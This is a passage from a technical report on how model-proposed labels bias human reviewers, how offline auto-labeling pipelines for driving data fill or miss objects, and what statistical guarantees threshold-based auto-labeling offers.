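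No two of the three annotators added the same lesion, so each addition was either a real lesion that the other two had left out or a false one. But when all three kept a lesion that the model had proposed, they agreed on it automatically. The lack of overlap among the additions suggests that even people who search for missing objects search unevenly, and that the addition rate may depend as much on the reviewer as on the object.

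The study doesn't give an addition rate, though, because nobody knows how many lesions the model missed. If it missed about 60, counting each lesion once for every annotator who could have added it, the 49 additions would cover about 80% of them, but if it missed 500, they would cover only about 10%.

The unassisted first phase isn't a proper control, because only one person took part in both phases and the two new annotators were less experienced than the two they replaced. With 16 photographs and three annotators, one person's habits can also change the totals considerably, as happened with the hemorrhages. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the maps biased the annotators, and say this would take a separate study with maps of varying quality.

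Annotators agreed much more when they had the model's maps. The average IoU between two annotators' marked pixels rose from 0.16 by hand to 0.71 with the maps. The paper also reports 0.47 for the manual phase, but that figure counts only lesions that at least two annotators had found, so it isn't comparable with 0.71.

Most of this new agreement came from the shared starting point. The annotators changed the outlines of only four of the 448 lesions they kept, and the other outlines stayed identical from one annotator to the next. Agreement rose most for microaneurysms, from 0.37 to 0.99 on an F1 score that compares which lesions two people found. Working by hand, all three specialists had marked the same microaneurysm only 10% of the time, so they would not have reached near-perfect agreement by judging each lesion afresh.

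Agreement between people who started from the same model map is not evidence that the map was right, although it may have been. In interviews after the manual phase, the researchers learned that some of the spots marked as microaneurysms were dust on the camera lens. If a model's map had contained the same mistake and all three annotators had kept it, their agreement would have looked perfect.

There is even less evidence on omissions in driving images. Participants in the KITTI experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues couldn't add boxes, and the SAM 3 video test counted all labeled objects, including those the model had already found. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers add a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that the model missed. The rates of 25% and 60% assumed in the earlier example could be too high or too low.

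### Whether reviewers move misplaced boxes

The evidence on box placement is better. In the experiment with colored box borders by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 120 participants each worked on 15 images, for a total of 1,800 trials. Everyone saw the detector's boxes, so there was no unassisted control group. Half used an ordinary review screen. The other half saw borders colored by the detector's certainty, from blue for the most certain boxes to red for the least certain.

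The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 86.9% with the researchers' own careful labels. Participants with the ordinary screen raised this to 88.3%, and those with the colored boxes raised it to 89.0%, 0.70 points higher. Both groups scored well above KITTI's original human labels, which had an average IoU of 84.7%. Even with the colors, participants closed only about 16% of the gap between the detector's boxes and a perfect fit, although no group of people would reach 100%.

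The records of individual edits help explain why. With the ordinary screen, people were more likely to adjust boxes to which the detector had given high confidence, many of which already fit well. They left most of the low-confidence boxes alone, although those needed more correction. One possible reason is that it is easier to align a box with the edges of a fully visible car than with those of a half-hidden one. With the colors, people edited low-confidence boxes more often than high-confidence ones.

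The colors also cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds, or 7.2%. The evidence for this saving is weaker than for the gain in fit, since the saving is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which doesn't account for a possible slowdown. On images where the detector had high confidence in its boxes, the colors did not significantly improve fit or speed. The gain in fit was clearest on images of medium difficulty, and the time saving on the hardest ones.

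Participants needed no labeling experience, but they had to improve the boxes on a practice image to qualify. A less carefully screened workforce might therefore correct even less.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also found that people who saw the colors edited the blue, low-uncertainty boxes less often than people using the ordinary screen did. This saves time if the detector's uncertainty estimates are reliable. But the researchers warn that if the detector assigns low uncertainty to a badly placed box, the blue border makes a reviewer less likely to fix it. They recommend sending some low-uncertainty boxes for explicit review and tracking how often reviewers correct them.

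#### How much of an error remains after correction

Radiotherapy provides a more direct way to measure how far people correct a misplaced outline. In bladder cancer treatment, software can transfer the outline of the target area from an earlier scan to a new one, which a physician then corrects. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians corrected outlines produced by three different methods, without being told which method had produced which outline. Over three sessions, they corrected different starting outlines for the same scans.

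Nobody drew an outline from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would do better without software. It can still isolate the effect of the starting outline, because the same physician corrected the same anatomy from different starting points. If the corrections had been complete, the starting point would not have affected the result.

The starting outline made a large difference to the corrected one. The researchers compared 13 short stretches of outline on which two of the methods differed by more than 5 millimeters. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the stretch that started further from the true position also ended further from it. On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction, so an outline that began 10 millimeters off would end about 7 millimeters off. The most thorough physician left 43% of the error, and the least thorough removed essentially none.

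The physicians corrected the worse outline more in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they were not simply accepting what they saw. They usually moved it in the right direction but stopped too soon, as is typical of anchoring. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with under two years.

Guberina and colleagues then combined all 13 physicians' corrections into one consensus outline, which still contained about 62% of the original error. That isn't reliably better than the average for a single physician. Combining corrections cancels errors that point in different directions, but the starting outline had biased everyone in the same direction. For the same reason, a second reviewer who sees the same proposed box is a weaker safeguard than one who labels the object independently.

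The 70% comes from one hospital and from stretches chosen because the two methods disagreed there, so it describes the difficult parts of an outline. But the physicians treated the rest of the outline similarly, leaving about 75% of the much smaller differences between the methods after correction.

#### Corrected outlines compared with outlines drawn by hand

*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) did include an unassisted comparison. Two oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, and two months later they corrected a commercial model's outlines for the same patients. A panel of three experts drew the reference outlines. The scores below are Dice coefficients from 25 patients. A Dice coefficient is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes,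 so a perfect match scores 1.

| Organ and oncologist | Model alone | Model's outline, corrected | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, first oncologist | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Prostate, second oncologist | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Rectum, first oncologist | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Rectum, second oncologist | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder, first oncologist | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Bladder, second oncologist | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

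Correcting the model's prostate outlines closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the model's outlines and manual ones, but both oncologists were still more accurate when they drew the outlines from scratch. The bladder has clearer edges, and the model already outlined it well. Corrected bladder outlines were at least as good as manual ones.

The oncologists' prostate outlines agreed more closely with each other when they corrected the model's version than when they drew by hand, with overlap rising from 0.78 to 0.89, but the corrected outlines were less accurate. A labeling team that measured quality by agreement between reviewers would have chosen the less accurate set.

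Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have trusted the model too much, or may have decided that its outlines were good enough and not worth more time. The second explanation is plausible because when the researchers made a new treatment plan for each set of outlines, every plan met the hospital's dose criteria. The study included only two oncologists and one model, so it can't settle the question. A small error stays in the label whether the reviewer overlooks it or knowingly leaves it.

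### When proposals help or do little harm

In the KITTI, bladder and prostate studies, labels that people had reviewed were better than the algorithm's own output, and the pathologists' average error fell when they saw a model's estimates. Schmarje and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 54 people in which proposals made labeling faster and more accurate, and another in which suggestions for labeling medical texts introduced no notable bias. These results clearly favor having people check a model's labels over leaving them unchecked.

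The choice between correcting proposals and labeling by hand is less clear. Proposals seem to do the least harm when the right answer is easy to see and the model usually finds it, as with the bladder, and more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the prostate's edges or the mouse bones. If the same holds for driving data, pre-labeling should work well for a nearby car in daylight and less well for a pedestrian half hidden behind it. Because a dataset contains far more easy objects than hard ones, pre-labeling can improve its average label quality while making the hardest labels worse.

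Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, report one of the more reassuring results. They had 18 people mark events in ambiguous, surveillance-style videos and label each event as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos with a model's proposals and five different ones without. The proposals cut the average time by 23%, and the labels matched a human consensus about equally well in both conditions, with scores of 0.64 and 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The variety of classes people chose also hardly changed.

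The participants also edited the proposals much more than the retinal annotators did. They left only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged, moved the start or end of 65%, and gave 50% a different label. The proposals still brought different people's start and end times closer together. For events that several people had marked, the spread in end times fell from 2.1 seconds to 1.2. The task has no exact right answer, so some of this may be a useful reduction in random variation.

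This is evidence that people can use proposals without adopting all of the model's judgments, but the comparison with the consensus is weaker than it looks. Gutiérrez and colleagues built each video's consensus from all six annotations of that video, including those made with proposals. If the proposals biased people, they biased the consensus too, which would make the assisted labels look better. The researchers also scored each annotation against a consensus that it had helped to form. And although participants changed most of the proposals, they never deleted one.

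The emissions experiment also found, reassuringly, that the accuracy of the first few proposals had little effect on how people judged later ones. Beck and colleagues had expected first impressions to matter, so they made the first three proposals all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Someone who sees three correct proposals might stop checking, and someone who sees three wrong ones might distrust the rest. Over the next seven tables, however, the two groups accepted wrong proposals and rejected correct ones at about the same rates.

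Beck and colleagues suggest that people either judged each proposal separately or already had firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. The result counts against the idea that a few early mistakes by the model will make reviewers more careful, or that a good start will make them careless. But the whole task took about nine minutes, which is too short to show how a professional reviewer's attention changes over a working day, when she may see thousands of correct boxes before a wrong one appears.

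## Labeling recorded drives offline without a person on each frame

Offline auto-labeling scales by removing the reviewer who would search each frame and could add a pedestrian the model missed. It relies instead on later frames and on computing time, often minutes for a few seconds of driving.

Waymo's 3D Auto Labeling, described in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, set the pattern that most later systems follow. It uses lidar scans but no camera images.

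### How 3D Auto Labeling turns a drive into labels

The system takes a sequence of scans, such as the 200 scans of a 20-second Waymo scene, along with the recording car's position at each scan, and processes them in five steps.

1. A detector looks for objects in every frame. It combines the points of five consecutive scans, runs on ten rotated copies of the scene, and merges the resulting boxes.
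2. A tracker discards boxes with a confidence below 0.1 and links the rest from frame to frame, so that one car's boxes form a track.
3. For each track, the software cuts out the lidar points in and just around the boxes. It converts them to fixed world coordinates, which removes the recording car's own motion.
4. A simple classifier decides whether the object stood still throughout the recording. For a static object, a model merges the points from all frames and fits a single box. For a moving object, another model fits a new box in each frame, using the points from two frames before to two frames after and the positions of up to 101 boxes in the track.
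5. The software converts the refined boxes back to each frame's coordinates and stores them as labels.

The system treats every pedestrian as moving, because even people who stand still move their arms and heads. Tracks with fewer than seven detections skip the fourth step, so their unrefined boxes become labels. On one GPU, detection takes about 15 minutes for a 20-second recording, and the other steps take 28 seconds.

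The paper measures accuracy by average precision (AP), which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall and equals 100 for a perfect detector. For vehicles at the usual IoU threshold of 0.7, a single-frame version of the detector scored 74.6, the five-frame version with rotated copies 79.7, and the full system 84.5. At a threshold of 0.8, which requires a closer fit, the scores were 43.3, 49.4 and 57.8. Tracking and refinement therefore added 4.8 points at the usual threshold and 8.4 at the stricter one. For pedestrians at the usual threshold of 0.5, they added about one point, from 81.8 to 82.9.

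### Why later frames repair earlier ones

Suppose the recording car approaches a parked hatchback half hidden behind a van. Two seconds into the recording, the lidar returns only a dozen points from the hatchback, all from one rear corner, and the detector proposes a box 2 meters long with a confidence of 0.2. Three seconds later, the recording car is beside the hatchback. The lidar returns hundreds of points from the hatchback's whole side, and the detector proposes a box 4 meters long with a confidence of 0.95.

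The tracker links the two boxes, and the classifier marks the hatchback as static. The refinement model starts from the most confident box, merges the points from every frame in the track, and fits one 4-meter box. The software writes that box back into the earlier frame, so the label at two seconds now covers the front of the hatchback, although no laser pulse had reached the front by then.

Software in a moving car can't do this, because at two seconds it hasn't yet recorded the better view. The Waymo researchers measured how much future frames help by refining the boxes around static vehicles with and without them. With the whole recording, 56.9% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.8 with the dataset's labels, compared with 49.2% with past frames only. For moving vehicles, the difference was smaller, 65.8% against 62.7%.

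Much of the benefit for static vehicles comes from choosing the best view. A version that refined each box with the points of a single frame, but could start from the most confident box in the whole recording, reached 50.3%, slightly better than using all the points from the past.

### Why an object that no frame detects stays missing

Suppose a person is sitting on a low wall beyond the van, and the detector never gives her a box with a confidence of 0.1 or more. The tracker then has no boxes to link into a track for her. The third step cuts out points only around tracks, so the refinement models never receive her points, even though the lidar recorded some in every frame. The Waymo researchers show failures from a busy intersection, including sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, and suggest that adding camera images could help.

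Extra frames can correct an error caused by a bad view at one moment, but they help much less when the model hasn't learned to recognize what it is looking at. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of finding a seated person in each of 50 frames, it would miss her in all of them with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the frames aren't independent, because she keeps the same pose and the same model examines every frame. A model that hasn't learned to recognize seated people will probably fail in the fiftieth frame for the same reason as in the first.

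Better tracking doesn't solve this problem either. When the Waymo researchers used the dataset's own labels to link the detector's boxes correctly, AP for pedestrians rose only from 82.9 to 83.0. They concluded that better detection would improve pedestrian results more than better tracking would.

### What CTRL and DetZero changed

Early offline systems also had trouble with objects that the detector found in some frames and missed in others. Refinement corrected the boxes in a track but did not fill its gaps. If the tracker broke one car's track into three pieces, the refinement model refined each piece separately and could not use a better view of the car from another piece. Two systems from 2023 dealt with this in similar ways.

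*Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes CTRL, which imitates experienced labelers, who first draw boxes in the frames where an object is clear, then follow it into frames where it is faint. CTRL's tracker fills gaps by predicting the object's motion. It also extends each track forward and backward in time, to both ends of the recording if the track is longer than 100 frames, and by up to two seconds at each end if it is shorter. Many of the added boxes are wrong at first, so a refinement model processes the whole track at once, corrects its boxes, and gives low confidence to those that don't seem to contain the object.

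Fan and colleagues counted the labeled objects that no CTRL box touched at all:

| Version of CTRL | Vehicles missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 2.05% | 2.21% |
| With refinement | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| With refinement and tracks extended forward | 0.87% | 0.82% |
| With refinement and tracks extended both ways | 0.48% | 0.53% |

Refinement alone recovered almost none of the missed objects, but extending the tracks recovered about three quarters of them. The number of confident false boxes did not increase. These results are good evidence that many misses are gaps in the track of an object that the detector found at some other moment.

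But the 0.48% comes from a very lenient measure, which counts an object as found if any of up to 200 boxes in the frame overlaps it, however badly placed or uncertain the box. A team that kept only reasonably confident boxes would miss more. The percentage also covers only vehicles that the dataset's labelers had marked. Half of the objects that CTRL still missed had fewer than five lidar points. Tracks with many misses usually lasted less than 2.5 seconds. This is consistent with how the system works, since a pedestrian who appears briefly between two parked vans gives it few chances of a good view.

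CTRL also deletes any box that contains no lidar points, even if the object is probably there, because human labelers don't normally draw such boxes. A car fully hidden behind a truck for one second therefore has no label during that second.

In another test, Fan and colleagues gave CTRL one correct box per track, taken from the dataset's labels, and aligned the object's points in other frames with it. AP for vehicles at the strict threshold rose from 64.9 to 76.5. A team with limited labeling time might therefore have people draw one careful box per track, although this would correct only the tracks that the system had found.

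*DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs its tracker forward and backward through the recording and merges the results. Only confident detections can start a track, but weak ones can continue it. Tracks stay open until the recording ends, so a car that disappears behind a bus can rejoin its track when it reappears.

DetZero also doesn't need to classify objects as static or moving. One model estimates a single size for the whole track, since a car's length doesn't change while it drives. If the car is moving, the software lines up its points from different frames as if it had stood still, so a clear view in one frame helps estimate the car's size in all the others. A second model corrects the positions, and a third recalculates the confidence scores.

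Ma and colleagues measured how complete the tracks were by the share of labeled tracks in which a single DetZero track matched at least 80% of the boxes. The new tracker raised this share from 24% to 40% for vehicles and from 27% to 45% for pedestrians. After refinement, the shares were 58% for vehicles and 52% for pedestrians, so the system still failed this test on almost half of the pedestrian tracks.

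Cleaning up false boxes also removed some boxes on real pedestrians. Before filtering, DetZero's detector found 97.1% of labeled pedestrians, counting a loose overlap (an IoU of at least 0.3) as a match, but only 7.3% of its pedestrian boxes were right. After filtering and tracking, 40.3% of the boxes were right, but they covered only 91.3% of the pedestrians. One filter deletes boxes that overlap too much with another box, such as a false "pedestrian" inside a car. This is usually correct, but it could also delete a real person leaning into a car window.

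### How the systems compare with human labelers

Both 2023 papers report that their systems label vehicles better than people do. Their human baseline comes from the 2021 trial, in which three experienced people independently labeled each of five Waymo recordings. The researchers scored these labelers' boxes against the dataset's released labels, as they would a detector's, and found an average IoU of only about 81%.

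The labelers' average IoU fell from 86% within 30 meters to 73% beyond 50 meters, where fewer lidar points show the vehicle's shape. The table gives AP for vehicles, calculated without height in the last two columns.

| Who drew the boxes | 3D, IoU 0.7 | 3D, IoU 0.8 | From above, IoU 0.7 | From above, IoU 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 86.5 | 60.5 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| 3D Auto Labeling | 85.4 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 87.6 |
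| CTRL | 90.2 | 66.3 | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| DetZero | 90.2 | 67.6 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

3D Auto Labeling came within about one point of the human labelers at the usual 3D threshold. CTRL and DetZero beat the labelers by nearly four points, and by more at the strict threshold. On these recordings, those two systems reproduced the dataset's vehicle boxes better than a typical experienced labeler did.

The claim that they beat people at labeling is broader, and the evidence for it is weaker. The five recordings total 100 seconds of driving, and the comparison covers no pedestrians or cyclists. AP also requires a confidence score for every box, but the human labelers gave none, so the researchers used the number of lidar points in each box instead. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that human confidence scores may be inaccurate and can affect such results considerably. By contrast, both Fan's and Ma's teams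 trained their systems to predict how well each box would match the dataset's label.

The two research groups also disagree about what the human labelers saw. Ma and colleagues say the labelers worked from single frames, whereas the dataset's own labels drew on several. The Waymo researchers say the labelers followed the dataset's own protocol, and their account is presumably more reliable because they ran the trial. But if the labelers did work from single frames, the comparison was unfair to them.

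The models also have the advantage of training on the dataset's labels, so they could pick up its conventions, such as including side mirrors in a vehicle's box. A person who drew an equally sensible box without the mirrors would lose points. Driving datasets can also contain systematic errors, such as the timing errors addressed in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026). A model that reproduces such errors scores better than a person who avoids them.

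### Why these comparisons can't reveal objects missing from both sets of labels

Every score in the table is measured against the dataset's own labels, so the scores can't show what those labels leave out. Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles and the dataset labels 96. If an offline system finds 95 of the 96 and none of the other four, its measured recall is 99%, but its true recall is 95%. If a human labeler finds all 100, her four extra boxes count as false alarms, so the comparison favors the system on the four vehicles that only she found.

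Fan and colleagues also checked whether the dataset's labels were right. They asked experienced labelers, who could see each vehicle's lidar points over time, to carefully draw new boxes for 1,000 "hard vehicles". The new boxes, seen from above, agreed better with CTRL's predictions than with the dataset's labels. This is evidence that some of Waymo's boxes are misplaced and that CTRL's are often better.

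But this test also doesn't measure omissions, because it includes only vehicles that both the original labelers and CTRL had found. The researchers drew the 1,000 vehicles from existing labels whose best-matching CTRL box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.7. This excluded any vehicle without a label, as well as any labeled vehicle that CTRL missed outright, because no CTRL box overlapped it enough.

### The distant pedestrians missing from DetZero's labels

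The researchers' counts suggest that offline labels miss more distant vehicles than human labels do. In the 2021 trial, the human labels included 6,135 vehicle boxes beyond 50 meters that had a counterpart in the dataset, while 3D Auto Labeling had 5,338, or 13% fewer. Within 30 meters, the difference was less than 2%. The automatic boxes beyond 50 meters fit better on average, with an IoU of 76% against 73% for the human ones. Part of that advantage may come from leaving out some of the hardest vehicles, since an omitted vehicle doesn't lower the average.

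DetZero's developers noticed a similar pattern. They trained the system on 10% of Waymo's training recordings and used it to label the other 90%. When they inspected the results, they found fewer pedestrians than in the human labels, especially hard ones far away. They also counted the boxes in both sets, in millions:

| Object and number of lidar points | Dataset's labels | DetZero labels that match them | Share matched |
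|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, five or more | 3.44 | 2.87 | 83% |
| Vehicles, fewer than five | 0.50 | 0.17 | 34% |
| Pedestrians, five or more | 1.54 | 1.29 | 84% |
| Pedestrians, fewer than five | 0.30 | 0.16 | 53% |

These counts include only DetZero boxes that met the usual IoU threshold, so some of the shortfall comes from misplaced boxes, since it is hard to place a box accurately around four points. Objects can also have few points because they are hidden rather than distant. Still, the counts fit what the researchers saw, and a detector will often miss an object that only four laser pulses reach.

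Ma and colleagues trained a smaller detector on the 10% of human labels plus DetZero's labels for the rest. It scored an AP of 78.9 on pedestrians, compared with 77.5 when trained on human labels alone. On vehicles, the mixed labels did slightly worse, 74.4 against 75.4.

Ma and colleagues explain that a detector trained on DetZero's labels outputs fewer false boxes. This makes sense because a detector that rarely sees a label on a faint cluster of points learns not to predict a box there. It avoids many false alarms, and if it loses only a few correct detections, its AP rises. But those few can be distant people, whom a fast-moving car needs to detect early. A higher AP is therefore not evidence that the training labels were complete.

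### OpenBox and labels from a 2D foundation model

The systems from 2021 and 2023 all learned from human 3D labels. *OpenBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces those labels with 2D foundation models, large general-purpose models that others trained on huge image collections. Grounding DINO finds objects in a camera image that match a text prompt, and SAM 2, a successor to the Segment Anything model, outlines them and follows them from frame to frame.

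The software projects the lidar points onto the image and assigns the points inside each object's outline to that object. Some of these points belong to a nearby wall or guardrail, because the outlines and the alignment between the sensors are imperfect. OpenBox therefore groups the lidar points by 3D position alone and keeps only the groups that overlap well with the points from the outline.

The software fits boxes differently depending on the kind of object. For a static rigid object, such as a parked car, it merges points over time. For a moving rigid object, it takes the heading from the direction of travel. For pedestrians and other objects that change shape, it fits a tight box in each frame. If a rigid object's box looks too small, the software enlarges it toward the typical size for that class, which it gets from ChatGPT.

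OpenBox can label kinds of objects that nobody has drawn 3D boxes for, including strollers, dogs and fire hydrants. In one Waymo scene, it labeled vehicles that human labelers had not labeled in the opposite lane. A score based on the human labels would count those boxes as false alarms.

The labels are still much less accurate than human ones. On Waymo's data, a detector trained on a version of OpenBox's labels that covered all directions scored 39.1 for vehicles, compared with 75.7 for one trained on human labels. The scores for pedestrians were 37.8 and 77.9. With looser matching, OpenBox's scores rose to 66.9 for vehicles and 55.7 for pedestrians, so many of its errors are badly fitting boxes rather than missed objects.

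Accuracy again fell with distance. When Lee and colleagues compared OpenBox's labels directly with human labels in another driving dataset, from Lyft, AP was 56.6 within 30 meters and 6.5 between 50 and 80 meters, even with a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

Cyclists did worst, with a score of 7.1 compared with 54.9 for human labels. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to the prompt "bicycle", which affected cyclist labels throughout the dataset because it often led Grounding DINO to draw a box around the bicycle without all of its rider. They also warn that bad weather makes the 2D camera models unreliable, and that their errors carry over to the 3D lidar labels, which then often miss objects.

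### What developers and dataset makers do in 2026

Detecting, tracking and refining is still the standard approach. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes with Point Cloud* (2026) describes it as the pattern for modern auto-labeling and offers a new refinement step that needs no training. Teams could add this step to an existing pipeline, but it would refine only the boxes it receives.

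Models that combine camera and lidar data are often used to label 3D objects, according to *From Binary to Semantic* (2025). *VSRD++* (2025) instead infers 3D boxes from camera images from several viewpoints. Its running time grows with the number of objects, which is acceptable offline but would be a problem in a moving car.

Teams that use one system in the car and another for offline labeling have to maintain both and reconcile their results. Qualcomm's *MotionSync* (2026) addresses this by keeping the car's tracker and adding a backward pass over the finished recording. This pass uses later frames to correct each object's position, size and heading, fills gaps where the motion is physically plausible, and removes tracks that the lidar points don't support.

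A detector trained with human labels for 25% of Waymo's training data and MotionSync's labels for the rest reached 96.9% of the accuracy it had with human labels throughout. With only 10% human labels, adding the backward pass, which uses later frames to improve the labels, raised the detector's AP by 3.3 points over labels from the forward tracker alone. But the pass works only on tracks that the car's own software has already started, so it does little about objects that software tends to miss.

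The largest training sets rely on a small hand-labeled part. *STELLAR* (2026) describes more than 50 million training examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving. If the stretches don't overlap, that is nearly 140,000 hours. People labeled a subset, and the developers used it to train an offline model that draws on past and future frames from several kinds of sensor. That model labeled the rest, so any omissions in the subset could spread to the whole collection.

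Smaller projects use offline labeling to adapt object detection to a new vehicle. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), researchers recorded streets and bike paths in Munich from a bicycle carrying two lidars and a camera. Several detectors proposed boxes for the training labels, and software then filtered the boxes by shape and linked them into tracks. Combining detectors can recover objects that one of them misses, as long as they don't all miss the same objects and the software keeps boxes that only one detector proposed.

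Published datasets don't always make it obvious whether a person or a model drew the boxes. NVIDIA offers a dataset of 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries for training and testing, and its documentation lists the 3D boxes under "Machine Labels". In *Machine Labels Inquiry*, a question on the dataset's page, dg0987 reports finding the boxes in a folder named "obstacle.offline". A user who knows what "offline" means here can tell that a model wrote the labels, but someone who loads the boxes as ground truth may not notice.

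### How the Waymo Open Motion Dataset passes model output to other models

In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, offline labels serve as ground truth for a different task, predicting where road users will go over the next eight seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* reports that the dataset contains 574 hours of driving in six US cities and 7.64 million object tracks. Waymo's researchers considered hand labeling too expensive at this size, so models are both trained and tested on tracks from the 3D Auto Labeling pipeline.

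This improved on common practice. Most earlier motion datasets took their tracks from the software in the recording car, which had no access to later frames. Its boxes tended to jump around, and a prediction model could treat that jitter as real movement.

The researchers checked the offline boxes on the same five recordings as before. The offline boxes were about as close to the dataset's released boxes as the human labelers' boxes were, and closer than those from an ordinary detector and tracker. This supports using the tracks to study how vehicles move, but the check covered only vehicles. The researchers also report that 57% of the scenes have at least one pedestrian and 16% at least one cyclist, but these figures can include only people the offline system found.

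An omission causes different damage here than in a detector's training set. One scene in the paper shows a car waiting for a pedestrian to cross before it turns. If the offline system had missed the pedestrian, a prediction model would learn from tracks in which the car stops for no visible reason, and nothing in the tracks or maps would indicate that someone was there.

The missing pedestrian could also affect which scenes enter the dataset. The researchers searched a much larger collection for interactions, such as a car and a pedestrian coming close to each other. If that search used tracks from a perception system, as seems likely, a pedestrian without a track could not make a scene qualify, so scenes where the system missed the important person would be less likely to appear.

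One of the dataset's test measures has the same limitation. The overlap rate measures how often a predicted path runs into another road user's labeled box. If a model predicts that a car will drive through a pedestrian whom the offline system missed, the prediction doesn't count as an overlap.

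## Accepting confident labels without review and retraining on them

An offline pipeline usually stores whatever its last model outputs. A more cautious team can store only the labels the model is confident about and send the rest to people. This saves work if confidence is a good guide to correctness, so the team needs a sound way to choose the confidence cutoff.

### How threshold-based auto-labeling works

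Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyze a method modeled on commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. It gives each item, such as a photograph or a film review, a single class. The team first decides what error rate it can tolerate, say 5%. People then label two random samples, one to train a model and one, the validation set, to check it. The rest is a loop:

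1. Train a model on the human training labels collected so far.
2. Run it on the validation set and estimate, for each possible confidence threshold, the error rate among the items above it.
3. Pick the lowest threshold at which the estimated error, plus a safety margin for sampling error, is tolerable. Ignore thresholds with too few validation items above them.
4. Store the model's labels for all unlabeled items above the threshold. Remove those items from the pool, and remove the validation items above the threshold too, so that the validation set still resembles what remains.
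5. Have people label another batch from the remaining pool, add it to the training set, and start again.

The finished dataset contains human and model labels, but the model trains only on the human ones, so its mistakes in one round can't affect its training in the next.

Even a poor model can label well this way. In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles, but the model could only separate classes with a straight line, so it got about half of all points wrong. The method still labeled nearly every point, with an error below 1%, by labeling the region where the model was reliable, removing those points and retraining on the rest.

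### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem bounds the error rate in the stored labels. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where the team chooses *δ*:

error in stored labels ≤ validation error + validation uncertainty + pool uncertainty

The first term is the error measured on validation items above the threshold, averaged over the rounds. The loop keeps this error within the tolerable rate. The second term allows for an unrepresentative validation set and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of validation items in any round. The third term shrinks as the model labels more items. Both uncertainty terms are larger for more flexible model families, because these are more likely to contain a model that looks accurate by luck.

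Because of the square root, keeping the extra error below *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² validation labels per round. If the true error rate is 10%, an ordinary sampling calculation shows that measuring it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 validation items above the threshold. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 13,800. Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that a threshold method can't do much better.

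In an experiment on small photographs from 200 classes, with an error limit of 10%, the method accepted none of the model's labels when it had 2,000 validation labels. With 10,000, it labeled 32% of the pool with an error of 9.0%. Dropping the safety margin raised the share to 44%, but the error rose to 13.4%, above the limit. For film reviews with only two classes, 200 validation labels were enough to label 68% of the pool with an error of 2.3%, against a limit of 5%. Better confidence scores, the subject of *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024), could let a team accept more labels at the same error rate.

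The theorem assumes that people never mislabel the validation items and that these items are independent random draws from the pool. Both assumptions are doubtful for driving data. If the validation labelers overlook the same objects as the model, the measured error will be too low. Neighboring frames show nearly the same scene, so 3,500 frames from ten drives contain much less information than 3,500 frames that each come from a different drive.

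### How an average can hide a rare group

Two newer methods offer other guarantees. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of wrong labels among those a team accepts. It accepts a new label if the model is unusually certain about it compared with labels that people have found to be wrong. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that instead limits the error over the whole finished dataset, including expert labels.

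All three guarantees concern an average. Suppose a model labels 100,000 items, of which 1,000 belong to a rare group:

| | Items | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 899 | 0.9% |

A guarantee of at most 1% error holds here even though 80% of the labels in the rare group are wrong. A random validation set of 2,000 items would contain about 20 from this group. That is enough to reveal the high error rate, but only if someone knows to check the group separately.

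Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is certain about one group of items but always labels them wrong, and is uncertain about another group but always labels them right. Experts then spend their time relabeling items that were already right. The researchers are concerned about the wasted work, but if the first group is smaller than the permitted share of errors, all of its labels can also stay wrong without violating the error guarantee. They propose having experts label a small sample, then adjusting the model's uncertainty within each cluster of similar items until it matches the errors found there. This requires clusters that separate out the items the model confidently gets wrong, and enough labeled items in each cluster.

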